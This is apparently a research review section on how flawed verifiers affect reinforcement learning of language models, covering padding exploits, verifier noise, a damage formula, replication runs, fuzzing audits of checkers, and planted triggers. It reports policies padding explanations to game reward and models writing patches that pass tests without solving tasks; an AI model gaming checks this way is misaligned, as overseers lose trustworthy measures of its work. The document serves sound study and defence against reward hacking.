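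The sufficiency and recall-only verifiers give full marks to an explanation that cites every feature, and the policies learned to pad their explanations with extra features. In the first sufficiency run, the proxy reward on the unfamiliar rules ended at 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. By the end of training, the policies in the two sufficiency runs cited an average of 7.5 and 8.6 features. Their explanations had become slightly shorter, so monitoring for growing length would have missed the exploit.

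With the outcome-only verifier, the policy got no learning signal in 137 of the 150 steps. Nearly every explanation already stated the right decision, so all eight explanations in a group usually had the same reward. The policy's true reward drifted slightly down.

Noise diluted learning. With ten features, a 15% chance of misreading each one affects about 80% of explanations. Dilution could be as costly as padding in these runs, since 30% noise left the policy with a true reward of 0.641. The optimiser mattered as well. With earlier settings that had smaller groups, a higher learning rate and no limit on the size of an update, a run with 15% noise collapsed to 0.083. One run with the exact verifier fell to 0.401 under the same settings. (Both figures come from only eight explanations.)

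The other three defects did little or no harm, because those verifiers still ranked most explanations correctly. The verifier with an old set of rules scored explanations far below their true reward, but an error shared by a whole group cancels out when advantages are calculated.

These results partly support the strong claim. Three of the defects change the scoring formula, and a developer could have predicted their consequences from the formula alone. A score that checks one word has large flat regions, and a score with no penalty for irrelevant citations encourages padding. Arunkumar and colleagues predicted the padding before they ran the sufficiency experiment. The other four defects keep the formula but supply it with wrong information. Of these, noise did serious damage and the rest did little. Form cannot explain that difference, because all four use the same formula.

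### Why selection error and sign were informative

Group-relative training reinforces the explanations that score best within a group, so it goes wrong mainly when the verifier ranks them wrongly. Selection error measures these ranking mistakes directly. The sign of the verifier's error helps predict what the policy will learn from them. An optimistic verifier tends to overrate bad explanations, which pushes the policy towards producing them. A pessimistic verifier tends to underrate good explanations, which wastes updates but doesn't consistently favour any particular fault.

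Arunkumar and colleagues combine these ideas in a simple formula. Damage is the true reward lost compared with training on the exact verifier, s is the selection error, and u is the share of steps in which the rewards within a group differ:

damage ≈ β · s · u

The best-fitting β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run, s was 0.209 and u was 0.547, so the formula gives 0.207, and the actual damage was 0.204. For the outcome-only verifier, the formula gives about 0.07, but the actual damage was 0.158. The audit doesn't need the policy, but measuring u requires a short trial run. The trial is needed to tell padding from a lack of signal, because all three verifiers that led to one or the other were optimistic and had high selection errors.

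The researchers fitted the formula to 13 results, using an audit done after training, so it was not a forecast for these runs. However, an earlier audit on a single set of rules had given similar selection errors for most of the verifiers. Small differences in selection error also mean little, since the language-model judge had a slightly higher selection error than 5% noise but did less damage. The judge's scores had looked too generous early in training, and the researchers had informally expected the policy to exploit it. The audit correctly suggested that it would not, but this was only one run with one judge.

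More basically, an audit can find only the errors its test cases contain. One of the six kinds of test explanation cited every feature, which is the behaviour the policies later learned. An auditor who hadn't thought of this kind of padding would have calculated a lower selection error for the sufficiency verifier, and the policy would presumably have padded anyway.

### What a second implementation confirmed

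Arunkumar and colleagues then rewrote the training program in different software and repeated the experiment under eight more configurations, some of which used another small model, Phi-3.5-mini. They recorded their predictions before the runs.

The four patterns appeared again. The sufficiency verifier caused damage in all ten repetitions, and in seven it exceeded two standard errors. Policies trained on this verifier always cited more features than policies trained on the exact verifier. The recall-only verifier did more damage than the sufficiency verifier, 0.122 against 0.083 in the matching run. Optimistic verifiers did more damage for a given selection error. The factor was 3.2, compared with 2.3 in the original runs, but its 95% interval runs from 1.0 to 10.5.

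The size of the damage did not replicate. The sufficiency verifier had caused an average drop of 0.218 in the original runs, but the drop was between 0.017 and 0.096 in the new ones. The researchers tried changing the number of trainable weights, the numerical precision and the amount of training, but none of these explained the difference. The outcome-only verifier's results were also erratic, with a drop of 0.019 in one run and 0.094 in another that differed only in its random seed, perhaps because a policy that gets almost no signal can drift in any direction.

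With Phi-3.5-mini, the sufficiency verifier had a measurable effect only when the policy started from a better model. It reduced the policy's performance by 0.017 (standard error 0.039) after a short period of supervised training and by 0.087 (standard error 0.031) after a longer one. Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that a policy has to be competent enough before the exploit does any damage. This is plausible but not well established, because the two results differ by only about 1.4 standard errors. The weaker policy had also learned to pad, citing about one more feature than its counterpart trained on the exact verifier. Competence may therefore have more effect on how much harm padding does than on whether a policy learns to pad.

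They also tried 14 real access policies. The audit gave similar results, but the task was so easy that even the exact verifier gave no learning signal in 85 of 150 steps, and none of the damage was distinguishable from zero.

### Looking for errors before training

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) conclude in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* that developers need not worry much about a moderately unreliable verifier. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on small Python exercises and, with probability p, reversed all the test results for a whole group of answers. With p at 20%, the final score was within one percentage point of the 89.0% reached without noise, and at 30% it was 2 points lower. The uncertainty is larger than these differences. At 20% noise, the 95% interval runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better than without noise.

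The policy tolerates this noise because it still gets much of the correct signal on average. Reversing every result in a group turns each advantage A into −A, so if a fraction p of groups are reversed, the average advantage is (1 − 2p)A. At 20% noise, that is 60% of the correct signal. Noise that reverses individual answers does more harm because it changes the ranking within the group. This probably explains why misreading individual features did so much harm in the experiment on access rules.

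Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time the policy met a problem, so the policy had no consistent mistake to exploit. Training went worse with a realistic verifier. When a 4-billion-parameter model judged whether the programs would pass, its scores rose during training while the true score peaked at 70.4% and then fell. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the true score peaked at 87.1%. These are single runs, but they show why an error rate measured on random noise is a poor guide to a judge with persistent blind spots.

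Software testers look for such blind spots by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many awkward inputs. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, generated wrong answers designed to get past verifiers that contain common programming mistakes. A mathematics checker that accepted the first number in a response passed 83% of the wrong answers. Requiring a marked final answer reduced this to 23%, and a tighter numerical tolerance reduced it to zero. For code, refusing to count printed text as a correct result cut the share of wrong answers that passed from 55% to 26%, and hidden tests cut it to zero.

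Exploits were also easy to find. In 94 of 100 mathematics trials, Ray found one within two attempts when drawing answers from a fixed pool. But Ray had planted the bugs and chosen the kinds of wrong answer, so the high rates do not show how common such errors are in practice. In a smaller test of math-verify, an existing open-source checker, 10 of 60 wrong answers passed. All ten mentioned the right number without presenting it as a final answer, and some developers might accept such answers.

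An audit's result also depends on how hard the auditor searches. For 49 real software repair tasks, Rajan asked language models to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem. Claude Sonnet 4 found a patch that passed the tests but behaved differently from the correct fix on 22.4% of the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8%. Both models faced the same tests, so a low rate may only mean that the attacker was weak. Many of the differences were in cases that the task description didn't cover. When Rajan counted only differences in cases it did cover, the rates were 8.2% and 21.8%.

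Rajan's results also show why auditors should run the code instead of trusting a model's opinion. When the attacker couldn't see the correct fix, 31% of its passing "exploits" were the correct fix. When another model wrote new tests to block the exploits, 61.9% of those tests failed on the correct fix. Even an accurate audit measures only what a policy could exploit. Zhang's leaky test suite passed many wrong programs during training but had almost no effect on what the policies learned.

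Training tasks still need checking during training, even if they were audited beforehand. *Avalon-M1* (2026) audited its tasks in advance, then had to merge 305 fixes across 114 collections of tasks during training. Some tasks didn't work, and others leaked their answers, for example by leaving the correct fix in the project's version history.

Occasionally using a correct verifier during training can limit the damage from errors that an audit misses. In the experiments with planted triggers, using one at every tenth step mostly repaired the runs that had levelled off too early. The policy still produced the trigger, but it also learned to give correct answers. With the trigger "python", training still collapsed unless the correct verifier supplied the reward at every second step.
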